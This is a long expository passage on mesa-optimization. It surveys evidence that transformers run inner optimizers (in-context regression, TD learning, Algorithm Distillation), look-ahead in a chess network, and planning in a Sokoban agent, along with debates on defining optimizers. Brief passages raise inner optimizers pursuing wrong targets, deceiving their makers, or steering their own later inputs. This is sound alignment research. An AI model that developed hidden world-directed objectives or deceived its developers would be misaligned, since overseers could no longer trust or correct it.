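The layer's update is a gradient step on ½‖S k − v‖², with a step size β that the layer sets. Engineers built this step in, as they did with MesaNet, and a further step adds almost nothing. Saka concludes that the architecture determines the size of the gain. The comparison between softmax and hybrid models is suggestive, but the models come from different releases and probably differ in other ways too.

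For the softmax models, the gains mean that a gradient step can do something the forward pass does not. Saka thinks this is adjusting to the document's vocabulary and style. More text in the prompt barely helped: one model's loss on 20 books was 3.093 with a window of 2,000 tokens, 3.091 with the full 32,000, and 2.922 with the short window plus gradient steps. But these results concern adapting to a book, and a model that doesn't adapt to prose style by gradient descent might still fit a rule to a list of examples that way.

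Saka also wrote four examples of a legal task into the weights, and accuracy stayed where it was without examples, at about 73% for the 27-billion-weight model. This is weak evidence that few-shot learning and fine-tuning differ, because examples in the prompt did not help a third model on this task either (66.5% accuracy with them, 69.0% without).

### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

Many few-shot prompts, like the one that had GPT-3 correct grammar, are bad tests of the gradient-descent account. In "chat → cat, chien → dog, oiseau → ?", no method of fitting the two pairs would produce the answer, "bird". The model has to know French already, and the examples only show that the user wants a translation. Researchers call this task recognition, and they use "task learning" for cases where the examples contain the rule, as in the number prompts with a new slope.

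The benchmarks in this debate mix task recognition with task learning, and probably contain much more recognition. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models, including GPT-4o-mini, with simple classifiers that received the same examples. On SST-2, a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time with either one example or 30. One labelled sentence isn't enough to learn what makes a film review positive, so GPT-4o-mini probably recognized a task it could already do. The simple classifiers, which had to learn the task from the examples, got 68% with one example and 73% or 74% with 30.

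When the examples closely resembled the question, as they did for news topics, the language models and the classifiers mostly gave the same answers. The models agreed slightly more with a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar examples, than with logistic regression, a linear model fitted by reducing an error. Narnoli and Surdeanu take this as evidence that the models rely on retrieval, as induction heads do, rather than gradient descent. But the difference is small, and they had chosen the examples for their similarity to the question, which suits a nearest-neighbour method. Their linear model also used features from a separate program, whereas a language model would presumably use its own.

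A network that recognizes known tasks could still contain an inner optimizer. It could hold many tasks in its weights and adjust the share it gives each as it reads the examples. The small networks of D'Angelo and Flammarion did something like this when they inferred a few probabilities and looked up the rest. But nobody has identified such shares in a language model, let alone a rule that updates them.

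### A test that would settle it

The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* lists what a real answer must specify: which model the network fits, with which loss, how the activations represent it, and which prompts trigger the process. None of the studies of pretrained models specifies all of these, and most specify none.

A good experiment would use rules that the model can't have met in training, so that it can't answer by recognising them. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses artificial formal languages for this reason. Before looking at the results, researchers would write down a temporary model, including its features, loss and update rule, and derive predictions that competing methods don't share. Predicted mistakes are the most useful, as they were for the one-layer network, which overshot on large inputs exactly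 as a gradient step does. An untrained copy of the model and a nearest-neighbour method would have to fail the same test.

The strongest evidence that a pretrained model learns this way would come from changing its activations. In the hand-built regression network, the predictions for the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) fall short of their targets by 1 and 2 after one layer, and the second layer moves the prediction for the input 3 from 3 to 4.5. If someone changes the error of 2 to 3 between the layers, the prediction for the input 3 should become 5.1, and predictions for other inputs should shift in proportion to the input. There would be no reason to expect these numbers if the network were using retrieval instead.

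If a language model responded this way to many such edits, on rules new to it, its behavior would be hard to explain without an inner fitting process. A failure to respond this way would be less conclusive, because the fitting might use features that nobody has found or happen in a few attention heads out of thousands, and an experimenter who edited the wrong activations would miss it.

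## Networks that learn from reward or plan ahead with fixed weights

In reinforcement learning, the network's output is an action that affects what comes next. In the cases so far, the right answer did not depend on the output: the slope of a line stays the same whether the network answers 3 or 6. A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a number called the reward, and ends up in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training normally improves the policy by changing the network's weights. Some trained networks keep improving afterwards with fixed weights, because their input includes a record of their earlier actions and rewards. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace such networks back to 2016 in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*.

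In the early method, a form of meta-reinforcement learning, researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a network with a memory on many tasks, and let the memory carry over from one episode (one attempt at a task) to the next. Suppose each task is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts (a bandit problem). The training algorithm can't learn from a new row until the network has played it, so a network that earns a lot on new rows has to try several machines, keep track of the payouts in its activations, and settle on the best one. Moeini and colleagues note that the early networks did well only on tasks much like the training ones. One hypothesis is that the networks found the most similar training task and acted as if they were in it, much as Gibson and colleagues' memorizing network did with Markov chains.

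### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, got a transformer to improve from reward by training it only to predict actions. They first ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on thousands of tasks and saved every observation, action and reward as its performance improved. They then trained a transformer to predict each recorded action from the episodes before it. The transformer received the rewards as input, but its loss was only the negative log probability of the recorded action, as in training on text.

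Because the recorded policy keeps getting better, a transformer can lower its loss by predicting a slightly better policy instead of repeating the one in its context. If it then acts on its own predictions and the results go into its context, the improvements build on one another.

Laskin and colleagues tested a transformer in a dark room, a 9 × 9 grid where the agent sees only its own position and one hidden square gives a reward of 1. Each episode starts in the centre and lasts 20 steps. They trained the transformer on 2,000 learning histories, then started it on new tasks with an empty context. Its reward rose from episode to episode while its weights stayed fixed. A version with an invisible key and an invisible door has 6,561 possible tasks. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them, but the transformer became nearly optimal on test tasks that were mostly new.

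The ability depended on training data that showed agents improving. A transformer trained only on records of agents that were already experts failed to learn in most settings. Even with learning histories, the context had to span two to four episodes before the transformer came close to the best policy.

The bandit test differed more from the training data. In training, the rewards favoured odd-numbered machines 95% of the time, and in the test they favoured even-numbered ones. The transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm that had produced its training data. A network trained by the 2016 method matched the transformer on bandits like those in training but did worse on the reversed ones.

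The transformer also needed less experience than the algorithm it learned from. In the dark rooms, that algorithm learned from 100 copies of the agent acting in parallel, but each record covers only one. So the transformer can't simply be repeating the algorithm's weight updates, because most of the data behind them never appears in its context. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show what it does instead.

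It is also unclear what the transformer pursues. It may act to get reward, or it may imitate a learner that is improving, and both would lead to the same actions in nearly all the training data. The actions would differ if the original algorithm had a flaw, such as never trying the leftmost machine. An imitator would ignore that machine even when it gave the most reward. The reversed bandits can't distinguish the two possibilities, because the original algorithm also learns to choose whichever machines give the most reward.

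### Temporal-difference learning in the forward pass

When rewards can come late, an agent needs an estimate of how good a state is. The value V(s) is the total reward to expect from state s onwards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates values from experience. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the update

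V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The bracketed term is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that accounts for the latest step. A positive error means the step went better than expected.

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) built a linear transformer in which each layer performs one temporal difference (TD) update on the whole record. Each token holds a description of a state, a discounted description of the next state, and the reward. As in the regression layer, the network does not explicitly store its temporary model. The last entry of each token starts as the reward and becomes the current TD error.

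For example, take a corridor where state A leads to B with no reward and B leads to the exit with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.9 and 1. If each update moves the estimates all the way to their new targets, the layers compute:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Last entry of A's token | Last entry of B's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one layer | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
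| After two layers | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Information about the reward moves back one state per layer. A's TD error rises from 0 to 0.9 because the estimate for B has changed. TD learning is not gradient descent, because each update treats V(s′) as a fixed target even though V(s′) depends on the same temporary weights. These layers therefore do not necessarily reduce any single loss, and the term "inner objective" describes them less well than it describes the regression networks.

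Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to estimate values on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. The training algorithm was also TD learning, but it only pushed the outputs towards good estimates and did not constrain how the network computed them. The learned weights closely matched those of the construction, up to scale. The same architecture could also have run a true gradient method for this problem, but training did not find it. TD learning did not appear in the network when the transition probabilities or the state descriptions were the same in every task. Likewise, the next-item predictors developed a fitting procedure only when the hidden rule varied.

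Wang and colleagues prove, for one layer, that training on average keeps the weights in the right form once they have it, but not that training gets them there. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the TD weights minimize a pretraining loss when one layer is repeated without limit. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the account to softmax attention, where each state's estimate moves by a weighted average of the TD errors at similar states. The construction needs an operation that shifts entries by one position, which standard transformers don't have as a separate part.

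All of these networks estimate values but don't choose actions. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) go further with a linear attention layer that outputs improved parameters for a policy. But they trained the layer to copy the updates of a textbook algorithm, and a separate program uses the parameters to pick the actions.

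### Reward signals in a language model

Wang and colleagues trained their networks only on value estimation. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the same computation in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. In their first task, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. It played 30 episodes per run, with random choices in the first seven, and often found the best policy. The version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance.

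Q-learning is a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. It fitted the model's choices better than a version that counts only immediate rewards (a score of 2,729 against 2,864, where lower is better). A model based only on repetition scored 5,745, worse than chance.

To examine the model's activations, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express those activations as combinations of a few features. One feature in the 34th of 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. Switching it off made the model play worse and less like Q-learning, while switching off the least correlated feature in that layer did not make its choices less like Q-learning. In a second task, the model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a grid more accurately with the true rewards than with random ones. Switching off four features made these predictions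 worse, while switching off control features made little difference.

The correlation of 0.58 is weak evidence on its own, since it accounts for only about a third of the variation and the researchers picked the best match from a large number of features. The effects of switching features off are stronger evidence that the model uses something like a TD error, but they don't show that it applies the whole update rule. Demircan and colleagues say it is still unclear how the model computes these signals.

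Newer work suggests that language models often make little use of rewards. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) claims in its subtitle that they are in-context reinforcement learners. Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026) by giving models their earlier attempts at a task along with the scores. The attempts helped, but they helped almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, randomized them or left them out. The researchers then held the attempts fixed and tried 360 combinations of model and programming problem. The attempts didn't help in 213 of these, and reversed or random scores worked at least as well as true ones in another 133. True scores did better than both in only 14.

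Kwon and colleagues also measured how often one model reproduced an earlier program. When the prompt left out the earlier programs, 16.3% of the model's new programs matched one of them anyway. The rate was 34.3% when the prompt included them without scores, 30.5% with their true scores, and still about 27% when every score was zero. They conclude that the models mostly imitate what is in the prompt.

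These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Demircan and colleagues' first task, the model could learn which way to go only from the rewards. A model that writes programs has already learned a lot about what good programs look like, and when all the earlier attempts score the same, the scores can't help it choose among them. Model size may also matter, since the open models in the newer study had 4 to 9 billion weights, about the same as the Llama that learned nothing in the two-choice task, though the study also included mid-sized commercial models.

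### Look-ahead in a chess network

A network can also choose an action for its results without any record of past attempts, by working out where the action leads. The best-documented example is Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a network with a program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that receives one position, treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and outputs a probability for every legal move. It still plays very well without search, with a rating above 2,600 on Lichess.

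A network could reach that level by recognizing patterns. To find positions that require more than that, the researchers started from 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version of it did not. In one of them, white moves a knight to g6, black has to capture it with a pawn, and white's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should contain information about h4 before it chooses g6.

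To test this, they made a second version of each puzzle position with one small alteration, such as an added piece, that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations of a single square in a single layer with those from the altered position. The replacement had the largest effect at the altered square in early layers, at the square of white's second move (h4 in the example) in middle layers, and at the square of the first move (g6) in late layers.

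In layer 10, the replacement on the second move's square had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect on any other square (excluding the altered square and the first move's square) was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the later move to that of the earlier one. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million attention shares. When the researchers set it to zero, the probability of the right move fell by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18% in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting all 4,095 other shares in that head to zero had a much smaller effect. Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart, and the researchers found signs that these heads help work out what a piece could do after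 a future move. A simple probe could predict white's best second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

This is stronger evidence than most of the probing results on regression, because changing the activations showed that the network *uses* the information. But the evidence covers only hard tactical positions that Leela solves. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker on the other puzzles. The square of the reply did not show a comparable effect of its own, and the researchers could not establish why.

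The experiments also trace only the line of play that turns out to be best, but choosing a line requires comparing at least two. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot by position. Look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", and its subtitle states that learned priors override look-ahead.

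### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement, without a built-in model of how the game works. The agent is a recurrent network, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. It runs three rounds of computation per move.

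The researchers looked for evidence that the agent forms plans, that it evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and that the plans influence what it does. For each square, small linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. Together, the predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

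The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one level, the agent's activations first contained a short route that could not work, then a longer one that could. This evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is suggestive at best, because it comes from individual examples. The evidence that the plans influence its actions is firmer, because Bush and colleagues could change the plan in the activations and steer the agent into carrying out a different one.

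### Where the objective is

The three questions from the first section now get different answers.

| | What does it search over? | What does the score depend on? | Does it choose outputs for their effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | Unknown | Rewards in the record, if it computes a score | Apparently, though imitation would look the same |
| TD transformer | Value estimates | Rewards and states in the record | No |
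| Chess network | Lines of play | What the position becomes several moves later | Yes, in the positions tested |
| Sokoban agent | Routes for boxes | Whether a route gets the boxes to the targets | Yes |

The two planners' scores concern events that their outputs cause, although these events take place on a game board. The experiment with altered chess positions comes close to the test proposed for the thermostat planner. When a small change to the board altered what a move would lead to, Leela's choice changed too. But the researchers selected alterations that had this effect, so the result doesn't show how often it happens.

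It is less clear whether any of these networks represents its objective. The TD transformer's weights fix which entry of a token counts as reward, and the input supplies the amounts. The network would estimate the discounted sum of any numbers in that position, such as temperatures. In that sense, the input can change what the network predicts, but the network only makes forecasts.

The evidence from the chess network concerns moves. Leela follows the AlphaZero design, in which training pushes the network towards the moves found by a search program designed to win. The aim of winning may therefore exist only in the way training shaped the weights, with no separate part that someone could edit to make the network try to lose. The same may be true of the Sokoban agent. Editing its plan sends a box along another route but doesn't change the purpose of its later plans.

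Current AI assistants are trained first to predict text, as Llama 3 was, and then by reinforcement learning, which adjusts their weights according to how well their outputs turn out. This second stage resembles the training of the Sokoban agent, and it also resembles the meta-reinforcement learning of 2016 because it covers many tasks. Kwon and colleagues compared true and false scores in models that included such assistants, among them GPT-5 mini, and the assistants' gains from earlier attempts rarely depended on the scores being true. None of the studies described here looked inside such an assistant for plans like the Sokoban agent's.

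## Whether a fixed update rule counts as an optimizer

When von Oswald and colleagues first posted their regression paper in December 2022, readers on an AI safety forum argued about whether to call the trained networks mesa-optimizers. They took for granted that a one-layer network computes a gradient step, but disagreed about whether computing one fixed step on one fixed kind of loss makes a network an optimizer.

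### One rule or a replaceable objective

Those who accepted the label applied the 2019 definition, which requires an internal search guided by an explicit objective. They argued that the network qualifies because gradient descent is a search method and squared error is an objective. They added that an optimizer doesn't have to seek power or plan ahead, since ordinary training only adjusts weights to lower a loss and still counts as one.

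The blogger nostalgebraist replied that such a network doesn't represent an objective anywhere. A program that can compute the slope of any function is different from one that computes a single formula that happens to be the slope of some function. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), starting at w = 0, a program of the general kind returns −5 given the squared-error loss and −1.5 given the average absolute error, (1/n) Σ_i |w·x_i − y_i|. The regression layer can't take a loss as input, and it applies the squared-error formula to every prompt. According to nostalgebraist, it implements "gradient descent on squared error" as a single rule, with no separate objective to replace.

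nostalgebraist also argued that without this requirement the word becomes empty, because any program optimizes something if one may pick the function afterwards. A program that always prints 7 minimizes the squared distance between its output and 7.

This second argument is only partly fair to the regression networks. Squared error is a standard loss, and one gradient step on it predicts the layer's answers on thousands of new tasks, whereas a function invented to fit a finished program predicts nothing new. The argument about representation is harder to answer. The layer never computes its loss, and on inputs much larger than those in training, its step increases that loss. The formula for the step predicts both the good and the bad answers, so saying that this network minimizes squared error adds no predictions.

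The objection also limits what the result can explain about language models. A rule for one fixed loss might account for a model that applies the same loss to every text, but it can't account for a model that has to work out from the prompt what counts as a good answer.

### How much of a circuit may change

The forum post's author accepted that an optimizer should be a retargetable search process, one that can pursue a different objective when someone changes the part that specifies it. But the author was unsure how to apply this criterion to a network that a prompt could switch between minimizing squared error, absolute error and the largest single error, or to one that no prompt could switch but a change to one internal parameter could. The author also asked how much of a circuit can change before it becomes a new circuit, and suggested that there may be no clear cutoff, as with the word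 "agent".

A small change to the regression network could make it descend a different loss. The gradient of the absolute error is the same sum as for squared error, except that each example's error is replaced by its sign, +1 or −1. An MLP could write that sign into a spare entry of each token, and the attention layer could use p times the error plus q times the sign as its value. With p = 1 and q = 0 the network descends the squared error, and with p = 0 and q = 1 it descends the absolute error. The two losses can lead to different answers when the data contain an outlier. For the examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 10), least squares gives a slope of 3.33, while the absolute error is smallest at a slope of 2. Switching between the two losses changes only p and q in each layer, and the rest of the circuit stays the same.

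A layer hard-wired for absolute error, with no p to adjust, is as fixed as the original. If the prompt sets p and q, the network can be retargeted between two objectives, though someone who wants a fully general optimizer will still see it as one program with two settings.

The original layer is also more flexible than nostalgebraist's description suggests, because each prompt defines a different loss over slopes. To find the lowest point of (w − 7)², a user can enter the example (1, 7), and the layer will step towards 7. Suitable examples can express any quadratic with a lowest point, up to a constant. So the prompt specifies an objective, though only a quadratic one.

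*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post, argues that training rarely produces search because search uses computation that a network could spend on a better policy. In the comments, the researcher John Wentworth described search as a process that takes in an objective from a broad class and returns something that scores well on it. One issue there was how broad that class must be. The post uses a narrower meaning, in which a process evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. Gauss-Jordan elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations exactly, is not search in this narrower sense because it evaluates no candidates. The post's author also doubted that five steps of gradient descent would be "very search-like", since most of the work would lie in setting up the starting point and the error signal. In the regression networks, training supplies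 both of those and the step size.

The mesa-layer is an optimizer in the sense that it can be retargeted, but not in the sense that it searches. It solves its least-squares problem exactly, without trying out candidates, and changing its key and value matrices changes which inputs it fits to which targets without changing the solver. A household thermostat is also retargetable without searching, since turning its dial changes the target temperature but it compares no alternatives.

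Even a program that is clearly a search may perform poorly if only its objective changes. A route planner that uses the A* algorithm scores partial routes by their length so far plus an estimate of the distance left. If someone changes the destination but not the formula for the estimate, the planner may return a needlessly long route. The regression layer's step size plays a similar role and is tuned to the training inputs. A prompt with much larger inputs changes the objective but not the step size, so the layer overshoots.

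### Choosing from a menu

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Yu Bai and colleagues come close to describing a network that switches objectives on a prompt. They prove that a transformer with L + 1 attention layers can approximate L steps of gradient descent on many convex (bowl-shaped) losses. They use a simplified form of attention without softmax, in which the heads in each layer together compute the slope of the loss. Ridge regression needs at most three heads per layer, while the number needed for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no answers, grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error. The loss is therefore fixed in the weights, and replacing it means changing the heads in each of these layers.

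"Transformers as Statisticians" constructs two ways for one transformer to choose a method from the data. The first sets some of the examples aside, fits K estimators to the rest, and measures each estimator's error on the held-out examples. It outputs a blend of the estimators whose error is within a small margin of the lowest.

For example, suppose the candidates are ridge regressions with penalties 0.2 and 5. Fitting them to (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives slopes of about 1.92 and 1. If the held-out example is (1, 1.2), the squared errors are about 0.52 and 0.04, and the network favors the larger penalty. If it is (1, 2), the errors are about 0.006 and 1, and the network favors the smaller one.

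This step fits the 2019 definition better than gradient descent does, since the network has several explicit candidates, scores each one and favours the best. However, the weights fix both the candidates and how they are scored, and each additional penalty requires more heads. The objective of low error on the held-out examples is also the same on every prompt, and only the estimator changes.

The second construction is closer to retargeting, because the loss itself changes. One attention layer with six heads checks whether the targets are all 0 or 1. If they are, the transformer runs logistic regression, and if they are spread over other values, it runs least squares. But a prompt can only select between these two losses, not add a third.

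Bai and colleagues also trained transformers on mixtures of tasks with 20 input dimensions. One network was trained on problems with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, for which the best ridge penalties are 0.2 and 5. It came close to the best ridge regression at both levels, while networks trained on a single noise level did worse on the other. Another network, given 40 examples, matched least squares on regression problems and logistic regression on classification problems.

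These results show that the networks adapt their predictions, but not how, and Bai and colleagues left the networks' internal workings for future work. With mixed noise levels, the best possible predictor is a weighted blend of ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the data. A network that learned to approximate this blend directly would do just as well without setting any examples aside.

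### Learning or conditioning on observations

A similar doubt came up in 2020, after a forum post about the "spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms" that the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick had described. Recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning on slot-machine problems kept improving on new machines while their weights stayed fixed. Some readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimizers are likely to appear.

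A critic replied that any good policy for the task has to do this. A player who doesn't know which machine pays best must remember past payouts and use them, just as a network playing the video game Pong must use the ball's position. On this account, the network is conditioning on its observations. The critic agreed that "a learning algorithm" was also a fair description, but thought the result should not surprise anyone who knew reinforcement learning. The study had measured behaviour, which can't show whether a network searches.

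Another participant used weather forecasting to show that the two descriptions differ by degree. If rain always lasts two days, a good predictor forecasts rain after a first rainy day, and nobody would call that learning. If longer wet spells make further rain more likely, its forecasts of rain improve with each rainy day. If the patterns keep changing, a good predictor must infer the current pattern from recent days, and its probability model begins to look like a general learning procedure.

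For line fitting, minimizing a loss and making a Bayesian prediction can give exactly the same answer, because ridge regression with the best penalty does both. So we can't tell from this answer alone whether a network minimized a loss.

Conditioning on observations describes what a perfect predictor would do, and the update rule describes what the one-layer network does, so the two descriptions give different predictions when a network is not ideal. Suppose the hidden slope and the noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the best penalty 1. For the tripled examples (3, 6) and (6, 12), the Bayesian slope is 90/46, or about 1.96, and the prediction for the input 9 is about 17.6. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.4 gives a prediction of 162. On prompts like those in training, a large network could fit both descriptions.

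The Bayesian description is also flexible, since one can choose the starting probabilities to suit the network. Gibson and colleagues' memorizing network behaves as if only its K training chains were possible, and their counting network as if almost any chain were. Both condition on observations, but only the counting network predicts well on a new chain. One has to specify the starting probabilities to predict that difference, just as one has to specify the loss when calling a network an optimizer.

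### Search, control and computation at run time

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes the two partly by which choices matter. Only the final choice matters in selection, while every choice matters in control. Choosing among slot machines is therefore a control problem, even though the same machines are available every time, because the player keeps the reward from each pull. Botvinick's networks and Algorithm Distillation also fall under control. A regression network falls under selection, because its provisional slopes carry no penalty and only its last answer matters.

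Each layer of the regression network works much like a thermostat. It makes a correction in proportion to the remaining error but computes nothing that would show whether the correction helped. A controller that corrects too strongly swings further and further from its target, as the one-layer network did when von Oswald and colleagues applied it repeatedly without scaling down its updates. We would expect this failure from a controller, but not from a search for the lowest loss.

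Demski thinks control matters for safety too. A guided missile might steer by formulas and a simple model of its target without comparing options, so the 2019 definition would exclude it. Such systems could pursue the wrong target effectively. Demski expects them not to deceive their makers through explicit planning, because that involves thinking through alternatives, but adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident.

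In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge instead classifies optimizers by when they do the work of finding an answer. A direct optimizer computes a solution for each new situation, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer has learned from many solved cases to map a situation straight to an answer, which takes a lot of compute to train but little to run.

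With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortized optimizer converges on the best prediction its training data support, which may be a poor solution if the data contained no good ones. Outside its training distribution, an amortized optimizer is only as good as its ability to generalize, whereas a direct one can behave very differently from before. Millidge argues that the two therefore raise different safety problems. The objective matters most for a direct optimizer, but for an amortized one, the training data matter too.

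Training a transformer on regression problems is amortized optimization, since it learns a mapping from prompts to answers. The question is whether that mapping contains a direct optimizer. Millidge mentions in-context linear regression as a possible early example. He expects powerful direct optimizers to be difficult to implement within one forward pass, which has a fixed length and can't branch, but notes that a model could pass information between passes through the tokens it writes.

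Extra steps should help a direct optimizer. Von Oswald and colleagues' layer, trained to take a single step, kept lowering the error over many steps, as a direct optimizer would, but only after the researchers reduced the size of its updates. Liu and colleagues' 12-layer softmax transformer looks amortized, since it failed badly when only the scale of the targets changed.

| Case | Does it compare candidates by a score? | What can change its objective? | Do extra steps at run time help? |
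|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient layer | No | The examples, within squared error | Yes, with smaller updates |
| Layer hard-wired for absolute error | No | The examples, within absolute error | Yes, with small enough updates |
| Network that switches losses on a prompt | Not if it only takes gradient steps | The prompt, among the losses built in | Yes, with suitable updates |
| Constructed algorithm selector | Yes | The examples, within the menu | They improve each fit but add no new candidates |
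| Mesa-layer | No | The examples and the matrices, within squared error | No, its solution is already exact |
| Thermostat | No | The dial | No |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | A new rule for scoring positions | Yes |

None of the gradient layers fully satisfies the 2019 definition if "searching" means comparing candidates. They do satisfy it if following a slope counts as search and weights that compute the slope of a loss count as representing the loss. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post from a research training programme, argues that such verdicts are unhelpful because even an attention layer technically searches, since it scans many inputs and reweights them. The post compares neural networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of explicit calculation. It treats inner optimization as a matter of degree and the ability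 to make long-term plans as more important than the label.

The same post makes predictions that could prove it wrong, including that a model trained on the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit, will not learn the standard exact method. That method goes through the items one at a time and, for each possible weight limit, keeps the higher of the total values with and without the item. A network that learned it would compare candidates by score inside its forward pass, which the gradient layers don't do. The author who defended the prediction in the comments said that finding this method in a trained network would change their view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit".

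## Whether the inner objective concerns the outside world

Most of the networks described so far optimize something, but they do not choose outputs based on the effects those outputs would have. Here are the answers to the three questions from the first section for each case.

| Case | What does it search over? | What does the score depend on? | Are outputs chosen for their effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
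| One linear layer on regression | Slopes of a line, in one step | The examples in the prompt | No |
| Deeper regression networks | Weights of a linear model | The examples in the prompt | No |
| Next-item predictors | A matrix that maps each item to the next | The sequence so far | No |
| Mesa-layer | The same kind of matrix, solved exactly | Learned keys and values | No |
| Pretrained language models | Not established | Not established | Not established |
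| TD transformer | Value estimates | Recorded states and rewards | No |
| Algorithm Distillation | Unknown | Perhaps the recorded rewards | Imitation would look the same |
| Chess and Sokoban networks | Moves or routes | Later positions on the board | Yes, on the board |

For the first four rows, the answer in the last column follows from the formulas. If we idealize a next-item predictor as an exact solver, its whole computation is

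Φ̂ = arg min_Φ Σ_{t'<t} ½ ‖s_{t'+1} − Φ s_{t'}‖²

ŝ_{t+1} = Φ̂ s_t

where "arg min" means the Φ that makes the sum smallest. The search varies only Φ. The items s₁ to s_t are in the input before the search starts, so no choice of Φ can change them. The output ŝ_{t+1} appears only in the second line, when the search is over, and the loss in the first line has the same value whatever the network outputs. The regression networks have the same structure, with examples in place of neighbouring items. A ridge penalty or a preconditioner adds terms in Φ and the past data, and still none in the output.

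A system with a world-directed goal would compute something like

a* = arg max_a Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is a possible output, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the forecast of what follows if the system outputs a, and U measures how good each outcome is. The system now searches over the outputs themselves. This matches the definition in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment. Under that definition, reasoning is consequentialist when a system forecasts the results of its options, prefers some results to others, and picks the option whose forecast results it most prefers. The regression network makes a forecast, but not of what would follow from its own answer.

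### A model that reads its own output

Language models generate text by appending each output to their input, so their outputs change the data they later process. Would a next-item predictor run this way choose outputs that make its inner loss easier to lower?

Given the sequence 1, 2, 3, the exact solver fits the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) with a slope of 1.6 and a loss of 0.1, and predicts 4.8. If it reads 4.8 as the next item, the new pair (3, 4.8) lies exactly on the fitted line, so the slope and loss stay the same. No output could lower the loss, because adding a squared error to a sum can't lower its minimum, and any other output would raise it. So the exact solver always outputs the item that keeps its later inner loss as low as possible, and someone who saw only its outputs might think it chose them for that reason.

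A network that takes a single gradient step behaves differently. For the sequence 1, 2, 4 and a step size of 0.1, it fits a slope of 1 and multiplies the last item by that slope, so it outputs 4. At the next position the pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 4). One step from zero gives a slope of 2.6, which overshoots and leaves a loss of 21.4. If the network had output 0 instead of 4, the slope would have been 1 and the loss 10.5. A network that picked its outputs to keep the later loss low would therefore have output something close to 0.

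To steer its later input, the network would have to predict how well the next fit would go for each of several candidate outputs, then compare the predictions. The weights described in the earlier sections do not do this. A bigger network could, so it matters whether training would reward this behavior.

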